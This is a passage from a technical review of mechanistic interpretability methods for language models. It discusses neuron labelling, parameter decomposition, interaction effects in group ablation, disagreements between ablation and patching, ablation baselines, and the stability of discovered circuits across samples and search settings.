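A neuron that seems to mix unrelated roles can also turn out to have a single role when it is described by its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on two unrelated subjects, a program called John the Ripper that cracks passwords and the evangelist who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap also tested their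 explanations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of occasions, not of neurons, so it does not show that 99 per cent of neurons have one job across all the text they process.

In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, then added the neurons' output vectors to steer a model's behaviour. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. This result is evidence that the vectors are sufficient to induce a behaviour, but the unmodified model may produce the same behaviour by other means.

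### How many neurons a complete account needs

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports his concern that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers couldn't tell this from the labels, because the plan depends on what later layers do with the combination.

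Cammarata expects completeness to get easier with scale, since larger models have narrower neurons and each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but marks that claim as highly speculative. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues offers some support. On each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If weak activations matter this little, an account of the strong ones could be nearly complete.

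inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 per cent and finding how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 neurons per token.

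If 3 per cent of those 286,000 neurons were not understood, as in the Qwen3-32B audit, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be active on every token. The percentage may be different for Gemma, but this is why labelling a high percentage of neurons does not answer Nanda's objection.

The companion paper's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. The model it studied has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert intact. When inneratom-ai included it, the original rule kept about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the necessary share to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

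An audit on ordinary text can miss a mode of behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs, as with the head that stopped linking the parts of a year when the year was later than 1986. This matters because, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, one reason for developing interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had yet seen.

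These findings don't justify going back to sparse autoencoders, which require approximating the network before studying it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace circuits.

### Splitting the weights instead

Another proposal from Goodfire, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, was published five months before Cammarata's essay. It uses a different unit of analysis, on the view that neurons and heads do not always match individual computations. Its method, parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, like the one that ROME adds when it edits a fact. Each of these matrices can extend across many neurons or several heads, and can cover only part of what a single neuron does.

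Many different sums would add up to the same matrix, so the method needs further rules to choose between them. It looks for pieces of which as few as possible matter on any given input. The pieces that do not matter must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. For each piece $c$ and each token, a small trained network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then rebuild the matrix with every piece scaled by a factor $m_c$:

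$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, W_c, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can take any value from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay almost the same whichever of these values the pieces take.

Take two pieces, A and B, and suppose that all the others stay in place:

| How A and B are related | Remove A alone | Remove B alone | Remove both | What the rule requires |
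|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the job | No change | No change | Output lost | At least one counts as needed |
| They cancel out (+3 and −3) | Output falls by 3 | Output rises by 3 | No change | Both count as needed |
| Neither has an effect | No change | No change | No change | Neither counts as needed |

Removing pieces one at a time would miss the substitutes in the first row, while removing everything that seems unnecessary at once would miss the cancelling pair. That pair behaves like the writer and canceller heads that Wang found in Pythia, where ablating both together had almost no net effect. The rule covers both cases, but it does not settle which of the two substitutes should count.

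There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers test random ones and also use gradient ascent to search for the most damaging one. This adversarial search is the main change from earlier versions of parameter decomposition. It makes the test much harder to pass by luck, though it can still miss a harmful combination.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block with a small number of active features. They also gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and reconstruction accuracy, and less often split one computation into many near-duplicates. The researchers traced how pieces interact to produce particular predictions, then used this to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts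 emoticons. The edit changed the model as they expected, which is better evidence for a role than a label that fits the examples.

The model is much smaller than the ones that Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied, and the method, unlike an analysis of neurons, has to train a decomposition before there is anything to interpret. The method's stricter rule would still be a useful test of the neuron results. Tigges and colleagues set all the weak activations to zero together, which tests only one combination. If the effects of some of those neurons cancel out, the loss could stay low even though removing only half of them would do serious damage. Running the adversarial search on the weak neurons would show whether the model needs them.

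## Computations that no single component carries

Group ablation, which Tigges and colleagues used when they set thousands of weakly active neurons to zero together, is also the main way to detect distributed computation. Such computation depends on several components that substitute for one another, add their contributions together or act jointly. Researchers often conclude that a computation is distributed when they ablate components one at a time and find only small effects. But single ablations cannot test that conclusion, because it is about how the components combine.

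### The joint effect and the sum of single effects

Let $\Delta(M)$ be the fall in the model's score when an experimenter ablates the set of components $M$. The interaction between components A and B is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A\}) - \Delta(\{B\})$$

Suppose that the logit difference is 3 in the intact model. Three results that all end with the same joint damage have different readings:

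| Fall from ablating A | Fall from ablating B | Fall from ablating both | Interaction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | +2.0 | Substitution |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | Addition |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 | Joint dependence |

The top row corresponds to OR in the toy network and the bottom row to AND. The sign is opposite to the one Vaidyanathan and colleagues use because this formula sums losses from removal, while theirs sums gains from restoration.

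These interpretations have exceptions. Two components whose effects are additive can look jointly dependent if ablating either one reduces the score to chance, because ablating the other then can't lower it much further. A group of components can also have a threshold, like the early neurons in the weight-patching experiments, and the interaction is then positive even though no member could perform the computation alone.

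Researchers also give the signs different names. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that in AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, the separate effects of ablating some attention heads and some feed-forward units added up to 7.63, while the effect of ablating them together was 1.81 less than that sum. The paper interprets this overlap as redundancy. But the result would be the same if the heads fed the feed-forward units in a chain, where neither could replace the other. The paper also notes that nobody has replicated this single measurement.

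#### The cost of testing every group

Some interactions appear only among three or more components. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses a function that computes whether an odd number of three bits are 1. If random bits replace all three, restoring any one or two of the originals does not improve the prediction, but restoring all three makes it perfect. An experimenter who restored components only singly or in pairs would find no effect.

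The interaction of three components subtracts the pairs and adds back the single effects:

$$I(A,B,C) = \Delta(\{A,B,C\}) - \Delta(\{A,B\}) - \Delta(\{A,C\}) - \Delta(\{B,C\}) + \Delta(\{A\}) + \Delta(\{B\}) + \Delta(\{C\})$$

The same alternating pattern continues for larger groups. A group of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, counting the empty one. Testing every subset takes 1,024 conditions for ten heads, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the name circuit, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing only the pairs of those 144 heads takes 10,296 conditions, but misses any effect that depends on three or more heads.

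Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the name circuit and found that a head's importance depended heavily on which of the other nine were working. The contribution of inhibition head 8.6 to the logit difference ranged from 0.32 to 1.82. Name mover 10.0 looked slightly harmful when tested by itself (−0.24) but contributed up to 0.78 in other combinations. These are extremes over 512 settings of the other heads, many of which would never arise in normal use. They show that a single-head score is unreliable, but they don't give a better estimate of the head's ordinary importance.

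Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid the full enumeration when some of the responsible components are already known. They ablate the known set $S$, then ablate each remaining component $u$ in turn, and compare the effect with that of ablating $u$ in the intact model:

$$\Delta(S \cup \{u\}) - \Delta(S) - \Delta(\{u\})$$

This difference equals the sum of the interactions of every order between $u$ and members of $S$. With the three name movers as $S$ and 141 other heads as candidates, the method needs 284 conditions. Its ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, which is worse than chance.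 The method therefore finds partners of a particular set, and an experimenter cannot use it before finding a responsible component.

#### Controls for large groups

Ablating many components will damage a model whichever ones they are, so experimenters compare the chosen group with random groups of the same size, usually with the same number of heads in each layer. This control fails when the group is very large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines groups of heads that contain the induction heads and matter for predicting repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, the group had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in 17 layers, so any matched control had to overlap with it. The control shared 222 heads with the group, and ablating it destroyed 90.5 per cent of the effect. At that scale, group ablation can show that the model needs many heads, but it gives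 little evidence about which ones.

### Two tasks that differ in one rule

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give the clearest evidence that one computation can be concentrated and a very similar one distributed, in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained language models to track a state as a series of moves changed it. The moves form a mathematical group, which means that any two in a row have the same effect as a single move in the set, and every move has one that undoes it.

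D8 is the group of the eight symmetries of a square, four rotations and four flips. Q8 consists of 1, i, j, k and their negatives, which multiply by rules such as ij = k, ji = −k and jj = −1. These are the only two groups with eight elements in which the order of multiplication matters. For example, flipping a square and then giving it a quarter turn leaves it half a turn away from where it would be if you had turned it first.

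In both groups, each of the eight states consists of a visible cell (00, 01, 10 or 11) and a hidden bit (0 or 1). The move Q flips the cell's first digit, the move T flips its second, and two more moves undo these. The cell therefore depends only on how many moves of each kind were made, but the hidden bit depends on their order. From a state in cell 00, Q then T and T then Q both lead to cell 11, but with opposite hidden bits. The two groups, D8 and Q8, differ only in how the hidden bit changes. Making the move T twice restores the starting state in D8, as flipping a square over twice does, but in Q8 it returns to the same cell with the hidden bit changed.

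#### Editing the state

Shih and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on each group to write out the state after every move. They then edited the residual stream in layer 12, at the token that gives the current hidden bit. With $s$ as the current state, $\tilde{s}$ as the state with the same cell and the opposite hidden bit, and $\mu$ as the average activation for a state, the edit was

$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

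where $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the change that lies along 16 chosen directions. The printed token stayed the same. If later layers use this activation as the state, the model should apply the next move to $\tilde{s}$ and not to $s$, and write the opposite hidden bit next.

The model did so on 80 per cent of items in Q8 and 91 per cent in D8, compared with about 2 per cent for edits along random directions. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed with the move, so the edit supplied a state rather than a fixed answer. The time and date heads showed no such transfer. The effect depended on training, however, because the same edit did nothing useful in the original model or in one trained only on final answers.

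The full effect required editing only one direction in Q8 and two in D8, out of the 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream. In D8, editing the direction along which the activations differed most had no effect unless the edit also included the second direction. Here again, the largest activation difference was not what later layers used.

#### Finding the route

Shih and colleagues then looked for the components that carry the edited value to the place where the model writes the next state. They measured the edit's selectivity, which is the share of items on which the next bit followed the edited state minus the share on which it followed the original one. They ablated 38 candidates one at a time, most of them attention edges. An attention edge is the link through which one token position reads another in a particular layer, not a single head.

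In Q8, one edge in layer 22 accounted for nearly all of the selectivity. It runs from the token with the current hidden bit to the position that predicts the next one. Ablating it lowered the selectivity by 94 per cent, from 0.595 to 0.035, while the next-best candidate removed only 15 per cent. Restoring the edge fully recovered the selectivity. An edge that read the visible cell instead made almost no difference.

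The 94 per cent is a share of the edit's effect, not of the model's ability to do the task. With the edge ablated and no edit applied, the model still gave the right next bit on about 80 per cent of items, so it presumably has another way to get the bit, such as reading the printed token in layers before the edit.

In D8 the same edge was again the strongest candidate, but ablating it removed only 24 per cent of the selectivity. Shih and colleagues used the single ablations and two samples of test items to choose four edges, then tested that fixed set on eight new samples. Ablating all four together removed an average of 68.7 per cent of the selectivity over all ten samples. They call this result partial because they had set 70 per cent in advance as the threshold for a strong one.

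The single and joint effects in D8 give an interaction to calculate:

| Edge | Selectivity removed by ablating it alone | Extra selectivity removed when the other three are already ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, reads the hidden bit | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| Layer 19, reads the move | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Layer 25, reads the hidden bit | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Layer 23, reads the hidden bit | 0.069 | 0.258 |
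| All four together | 0.532 | – |

The joint effect is only 0.06 larger than the sum of the single effects, 0.472, but the last column shows that this small difference is the net result of opposite interactions. Removing the edge in layer 23 does nearly four times as much damage when the others are already gone, which suggests that it can replace some of what they carry. Removing the edge in layer 19 after the others does almost no damage, which suggests that its contribution passes through them or overlaps with theirs.

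Sets of four edges chosen at random from the 32 in the search removed a median of 0.055, and the chosen route did better than 99.6 per cent of 1,000 such sets. But at least one random set removed more than the route, and the maximum was 1.022. The route is therefore unusually important, but it is not the only important set and may not be the best, and nearly a third of the effect goes through something else.

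#### A compact state with a spread-out mechanism

The number of directions that store a value does not determine how many components use it. One direction in the residual stream is enough to store a bit, and if an edit changes that direction in layer 12, every later layer can read it and write part of the result back into the stream. How many layers do so depends on what the model learned in training. Similarly, the function vectors of Todd and colleagues are compact, but later heads still have to carry out the task.

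An experimenter can also make the converse mistake of inferring a simple mechanism because editing one direction reliably changes the model's behaviour. The edit shows only that the state passes through this direction. In D8, the experimenter would have been right that the state has a simple form, but wrong to conclude that the computation does too.

It is less clear why the two groups came out differently. The ten samples for D8 contain different test items but all come from one trained model, so another training run might produce a single strong edge for D8 or several weak ones for Q8. Shih and colleagues repeated the editing in Mistral 7B, but not the search for a route. Using probes, they found that the original Qwen model could already predict the next hidden bit about 75 per cent of the time in D8, but was close to chance in Q8. One untested explanation is that training in D8 built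 on a computation the model already had, while training in Q8 had to create one.

### When ablation and patching disagree

Ablation and restoration give conflicting results on real models, as they do in the toy network, sometimes more because of the prompts than the components.

#### The missing fruit

One experiment gave Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat a prompt that names four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango) and then lists three of them, ending "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", so the right answer is mango. The corrupted prompt replaced orange with mango in the list, which made orange the right answer. The score, the logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange", was 9.35 on the original prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

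Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 12 from the clean run to the corrupted one, at the last token, restored 79.9 per cent of the difference. Copying heads 4 and 9 separately restored 17.2 per cent each, but copying them together restored 74.8 per cent, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the computation depends on both heads jointly. Head 4 attended mostly to the fruits, and head 9 mostly to the digits and the word "Man". Head 4 may therefore track the items and head 9 the place in the list, though attention weights alone can't establish that.

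Ablating all of attention layer 12 on the clean prompt had little effect, and the model kept 92.6 per cent of its logit difference. The layer therefore looks dispensable under ablation, although patching makes it look central. But ablating it on the corrupted prompt moved the logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08, so the model no longer preferred the right answer to that prompt.

The experimenter concluded that the computation is redundant on the clean prompt and that corruption removes the redundancy, but there is a simpler explanation. In the clean prompt, the count follows the order of the original list, so a model can find "Mango" by repeating the list, which has "Grape and Mango" near its end. An induction head could do that without working out what is missing. The corrupted prompt breaks the order, and repeating the list would give the wrong answer. On this reading, the substitute for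 layer 12 is a shortcut that works only on the clean prompt. The experiment cannot confirm this with one pair of prompts, but shuffling the fruits in both prompts would test it.

#### A head number in a model for tables

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that takes table rows with known labels and predicts the label of a new row in a single pass. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the heads that move information between columns, three in each of the model's 18 layers. They used two artificial tasks, one in which the label is $ab + c$ and one in which it is the square of the sum of 50 numbers.

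On the first task, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 0, shifting the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any other head in any layer. Patching head 2 restored the most in layer 6. On the second task, ablating head 2 had its largest effect in layer 16. Gupta and colleagues describe this as one dominant head that is important in different layers depending on the complexity of the task.

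However, "head 2" is only a position in each layer's list of heads. Head 2 of layer 0 and head 2 of layer 6 have separate weights, and training gives heads no reason to have related roles just because they share a number. The result is better described as two tests picking out two different components. The change between tasks is also smaller than it sounds, because the layer 0 head was important in both. Ablating it on the second task still shifted the prediction by 0.066, compared with 0.074 for layer 16.

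Ablation unsurprisingly favours an early head and patching a later one, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. A head in layer 6 can already have combined information from several columns, which a head in layer 0 cannot.

#### Requiring both tests

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, require a set of heads to pass both tests. Their prompts for Pythia-410M contain 200 symbols, some B and some C, followed by 50 copies of A. The model chooses between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The count effect $\delta$ is the change in the logit difference between those words when the number of B symbols rises from 50 to 150.

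Ablation alone can lower the count effect simply by disrupting the model, without showing that the heads move it in the right direction. Patching alone can change the answer even when other components would keep the effect intact after ablation. Li and colleagues therefore score each set of heads as

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\delta - \gamma|}{|\delta|}$$

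where $\delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after ablation and $\gamma$ is the shift from giving the heads their average output under the other count. Recovery is the average over patches in both directions, and it falls if the patch overshoots. If the count effect is 2 and patching moves the logit difference by 3, recovery is 0.5. They built up each set one head at a time, always testing the set as a whole, and stopped at 12 heads.

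| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| C first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | About 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored below 0.1. The model and the counts are the same in every row, but the number of heads ranges from one to the maximum of 12. Even 12 heads did not reach the target of 0.85 for removal. The order of the symbols thus determines whether the same kind of effect looks concentrated or distributed. The one-head case also has by far the smallest effect, which may be why a single head can account for it.

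Testing whole sets mattered because the heads interact. Adding a head to a set lowered the set's combined score in 17 to 31 per cent of the cases that Li and colleagues checked. Ranking the heads individually would not have revealed this.

Li and colleagues also tested the heads on an ordinary-language task, judging which of two states more reports support. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating heads chosen on the language task itself lowered it by 15.2. Some of the transfer is therefore real, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may only help write "yes" or "no" and play no part in weighing evidence. All their main interventions were at the last token, so they provide little evidence about how the model counts the symbols.

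### What a failed search can support

When a search finds no responsible component, the computation may be distributed, but researchers may also have searched in the wrong place, used a score that the intervention cannot affect, or run faulty code. They often conclude that the computation is distributed without first ruling out the other explanations.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and scores how well the model predicts the effects of disturbing genes. Switching off selected heads had no effect on the score. Forcing their attention to be uniform left it at 0.703 or 0.704, and zeroing feed-forward blocks in either one layer or three left it at 0.704. The paper interprets the agreement of these three kinds of intervention as distributed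 redundancy. This agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one intervention explains the result. But the score would also stay the same if it hardly depended on those layers, in which case there would be no distributed computation there. If components do substitute for one another, ablating enough of them together should eventually lower the score, and null results do not show that.

The opposite result, full restoration, is just as easy to overinterpret. The later layers of any deterministic network compute their output from the state they receive alone, so replacing that entire state with the one from the clean run must restore the clean prediction, wherever the computation happens. Gupta and colleagues did this after each layer of TabPFN, restored about 100 per cent of the prediction every time, and took this as a sign of a highly distributed representation.

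The TabPFN experiments also include a null result caused by averaging the score, which made an easily located computation look spread out. When the model predicted the label of a single new row, restoring that row's own position in the sequence brought back the whole prediction. When it predicted 64 rows together and Gupta and colleagues averaged the results, restoring any single position recovered little. Each row has its own position, so restoring one can be expected to repair only one of the 64 predictions.

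As with the failed head transfers, a null result is more useful alongside a positive control. Shih and colleagues included one in a test of function vectors, with Qwen turning verbs into the past tense and Llama translating English into Spanish. They shuffled the answers in the worked examples, then copied in the last token's activation from a prompt with correct examples. Copying it after every layer from a chosen one onwards made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. Copying it after the chosen layer alone had 1.4 per cent of that effect in Qwen and −1.5 per cent in Llama. Copying activations can therefore restore the task, but the activation at that one layer and position was not enough. Information about the task may be stored at other positions, or the model may assemble it later, and the test does not show which. The function vectors that did work at that layer were 77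 and 26 times as long as the change the correct prompt normally makes. When shortened to the length of that change, neither vector had an effect above 2 per cent.

#### Layer-by-layer patching on factual questions

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) used 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one right and one wrong continuation. For example, a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has a headache should take acetaminophen, not aspirin. Marín ran the model on each question twice, once with the right continuation added and once with the wrong one. At each layer in turn, he replaced the residual stream in the wrong run with its value from the right run and measured how much of the right token's logit returned.

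In Llama-2 13B, average recovery was about zero in every part of the network. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 for questions in which a superficial cue favours the wrong answer, but with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín states that these results do not distinguish a mechanism spread over many small contributions from a localised one that single-layer patching fails to detect. The standard deviation in Llama-2 was also close to 1, so recovery on individual questions was often far above or below zero rather than uniformly absent.

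A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered fully at every layer, and by 138 per cent on one group of questions. Marín attributes this to a software fault. The code stored this model's layers under a different name from the other models' layers, so it inserted activations from the wrong depth that already contained almost the final answer. He excluded the model, arguing that a valid patch at the first layer could not restore the answer.

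The design raises doubts about that argument and about the null results. The right and wrong runs contain the same question and differ only in the token added at the end. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream at that token, every later layer receives exactly what it received in the right run, so recovery should be 1 at every layer, including the first, as in TabPFN. Values of 1.38 would still point to a fault in StableLM, but a working patch should have given a recovery of 1 throughout in all three models. In that case, the zeros in Llama-2 most need explaining, and an error in the code may have caused them.

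A contrast in the question itself would solve this problem. Replacing warfarin with a drug that is safe to take with aspirin changes which answers are acceptable, and the change comes well before the end of the prompt. The experimenter could then trace that difference layer by layer from the drug's name to the final token, and a null result at a given layer and position would at least mean that the information was not there. Marín proposes patching several layers at once as a next step, but this would not solve the problem, because a correct patch at one layer would already restore everything.

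## Repeating a localisation with other samples, baselines and training runs

Marín suspected a software fault in StableLM because full recovery at the first layer looked impossible. But most mistakes in localisation give believable numbers, and researchers usually catch them only by repeating the measurement with one choice changed. They can change the replacement for an ablated activation, the prompts, or the training run that produced the network. If the result changes, the first measurement may only have been imprecise, or the component may never have had the role, or may have had a narrower one than its label suggests.

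### What replaces the component

Ablation removes the information a component carries about the prompt, but later layers also respond to whatever replaces it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. For example, replacing a name-copying head's output with its output from another prompt may make the model favour a name that is not in the original prompt. Only the deletion effect measures how much the model relied on the component.

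Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \text{mean}_x \; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, c \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;\, c \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction with component $c$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. The constant that minimises the damage is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any one of them. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they cannot do less damage than this one. Resampling from unrelated prompts averages the damage over many possible values, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from these three methods must therefore be spoofing.

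Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on the name task. The middle column below gives the damage for the median component as a multiple of the damage from optimal ablation. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from the closest baseline, which uses the same sentence with random names.

| Replacement | Damage, as a multiple of optimal ablation | Rank correlation with the closest baseline |
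|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Output on another prompt of the task | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean over the task | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Output on the same sentence with random names | 1.1 | – |
| Best constant | 1 | 0.91 |

By this measure, most of the damage from ablating a typical component with the three common methods is spoofing. The size of an effect therefore depends heavily on the baseline, but the ranking of components by importance mostly stays the same, except under zero ablation. Optimal ablation can make a component look unimportant when it isn't, because the constant that replaces the component's output can preserve whatever it supplies equally on every prompt, such as the information that a name comes next.

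In an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a head's apparent role depended on the baseline used to ablate it. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that fires when a word or phrase occurs for the second time, then looked for the head that drives it, using 2,000 sequences that end by repeating an earlier token. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57 per cent, but replacing the output with its mean over the same kind of sequence raised the activity by 7 per cent. No head in the layer changed the activity by more than about 14 per cent under mean replacement.

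Head 3 probably adds a fairly constant amount that the feature needs to fire. Mean ablation preserves this amount, while zero ablation removes it. That would make head 3 a poor candidate for detecting repetition. Backup heads could still be hiding a real contribution, but the evidence that head 3 drives the feature no longer holds. A second feature, which fires on parallel phrasing, fell by about 30 per cent under both kinds of ablation of head 6, so the link between that feature and head 6 is better supported, though only in one layer of one model.

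### One circuit, many scores

The 26-head name circuit kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. Ablating connections instead of whole heads fits the circuit's description better, since it is described as a set of connections, but this raised the median score to well above 100 per cent. Taking replacement activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

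A circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, also depends on whether the averaging over prompts is done before or after taking the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89 per cent. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives the name circuit a substantially higher score.

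Scores on single prompts varied far more than the averages, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute the extremes to how the score is calculated. It is divided by the strength of the model's preference, so it becomes very large on prompts where the model barely prefers either answer. On verb agreement, they found that the worst scores came from these prompts, even though the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller there. The extreme scores are thus mostly an artefact of the division and are weak evidence about the circuit.

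Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. The program reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes that information and the program fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Conmy and colleagues had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct while testing three search methods that used resampling, and the methods appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

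In a case like this, the two circuits differ because the baselines test different things, not because either circuit is a bad estimate of the other. For the name task, zero ablation also tests for the parts of the network that decide that a name should come next, while mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that decision in place. The description of a role that appears under only one baseline should name that baseline.

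### Other prompts from the same task

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measured how much it changes with the sample. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the name task, verb agreement, and a task in which the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt. They chose each circuit, a set of connections, with attribution patching or its integrated-gradients version, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of using a single point.

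For the main test, they resampled the original dataset with replacement to make 100 new datasets and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried fresh datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. They measured overlap as the share of connections that circuits have in common, as Hanna and colleagues did in their circuit comparison, and error as the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the model's.

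| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under redrawing exceeds 0.8, and the average here is well below that.

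Part of the instability comes from variation in individual scores across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. But if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves an error of about 10 per cent, and 1,000 prompts leave about 3 per cent. Errors of that size would rarely change whether a connection far above the cut-off is selected, so much of the change in which connections are selected probably comes from those close to it.

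Better scoring makes circuits more consistent across samples. Wu and colleagues modified integrated gradients to weight each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 0, and stays at 1 in the second, where the gradient is 4. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2 and give a score of 2. The modified method gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, which is right if the component simply adds its contribution to the others', because the activation never moved while the output was sensitive to it. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits from the modified method overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients and were no less faithful. Circuits therefore vary between samples at least partly because the scores are imprecise.

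Changing the settings of the search caused the largest differences. On the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one setting gave a circuit whose overlap with the reference circuit was 0.071. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared one. This is weak evidence, because under all seven settings the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and failed searches can be expected to disagree with each other. The later-year task gives stronger evidence, since two circuits with errors of 19 and 20 per cent shared only about 3 of 35 connections.

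#### A change of wording

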